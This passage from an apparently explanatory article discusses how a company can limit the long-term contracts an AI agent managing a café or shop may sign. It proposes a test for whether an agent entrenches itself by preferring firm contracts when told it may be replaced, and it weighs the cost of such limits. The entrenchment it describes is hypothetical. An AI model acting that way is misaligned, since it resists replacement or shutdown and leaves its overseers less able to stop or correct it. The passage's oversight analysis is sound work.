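It can be hard to tell a forgetful agent from a scheming one by its contracts alone. To test for the difference, the principal could repeatedly offer the agent a choice between two contracts for the same service at the same price, one cancellable and one firm. In half the runs, the agent would also read that the company may soon replace it. A forgetful agent should choose the firm contract about equally often in both halves. If the agent chooses it more often when it expects to be replaced, that would be evidence of entrenchment. None of the experiments described here ran this test.

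A stock limit works against both a forgetful agent and one that wants to keep running, because it counts a contract regardless of why the agent made it. A forgetful agent makes promises that the limit does not count at random, whereas one that wants to keep running might learn to prefer them. The principal therefore has more reason to forbid such promises outright if it suspects that the agent wants to keep running.

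It also helps if nothing depends on a particular model. By June, Andon Labs had replaced the Gemini model behind Mona with GPT-5.5, apparently to compare how the two managed the café. The barista kept the same job, but noticed that Mona had become more of a micromanager. Such a swap is easier if the supplier accounts, phone numbers and passwords belong to the company, and if somebody other than the agent knows the suppliers.

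### What tight limits cost

The case against these limits is that an agent that can promise very little is not much use. A wholesaler delivers bread every morning because the café has an account with it. An artist leaves work with a shop because the shop promises to look after it. If Mona and Luna had only been able to pay in full for goods on delivery, somebody at Andon Labs would have had to arrange the electricity, the bread and the art. The principal also loses the discounts for firm commitments and may miss offers that lapse while an agent waits for a human.

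These losses occur every month, while the savings come only if somebody shuts the agent down. Suppose limits cost the principal $2,000 a month in lost discounts and staff time, but reduce what it owes at a cut-off from $216,000 to $50,000. If the contracts would all be worthless without the agent, and the chance of a shutdown is 5 percent a year, the limits save an expected $8,300 a year and cost $24,000. On these figures, the principal would do better with a looser limit, unless being able to stop sooner prevents at least $15,700 of damage a year.

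The principal can keep much of the benefit by taking on the long commitments itself. Luna could choose stock, set prices and recruit staff even though Andon Labs held the lease and the employment contracts. This takes human time, but a company signs few leases, and a person would probably want to read them anyway. The loss is greater for an agent whose main job is to negotiate long contracts.

Andon Labs' most successful business is also the one with the fewest long-term commitments. Its vending machine at Anthropic's office lost money at first but later became profitable, and the business expanded to New York and London, according to Observer. The business buys and sells stock without employing baristas or hosting parties. Petersson told Fortune that agents do better when the operation is simpler, so having few commitments may have had little to do with the machine's success.
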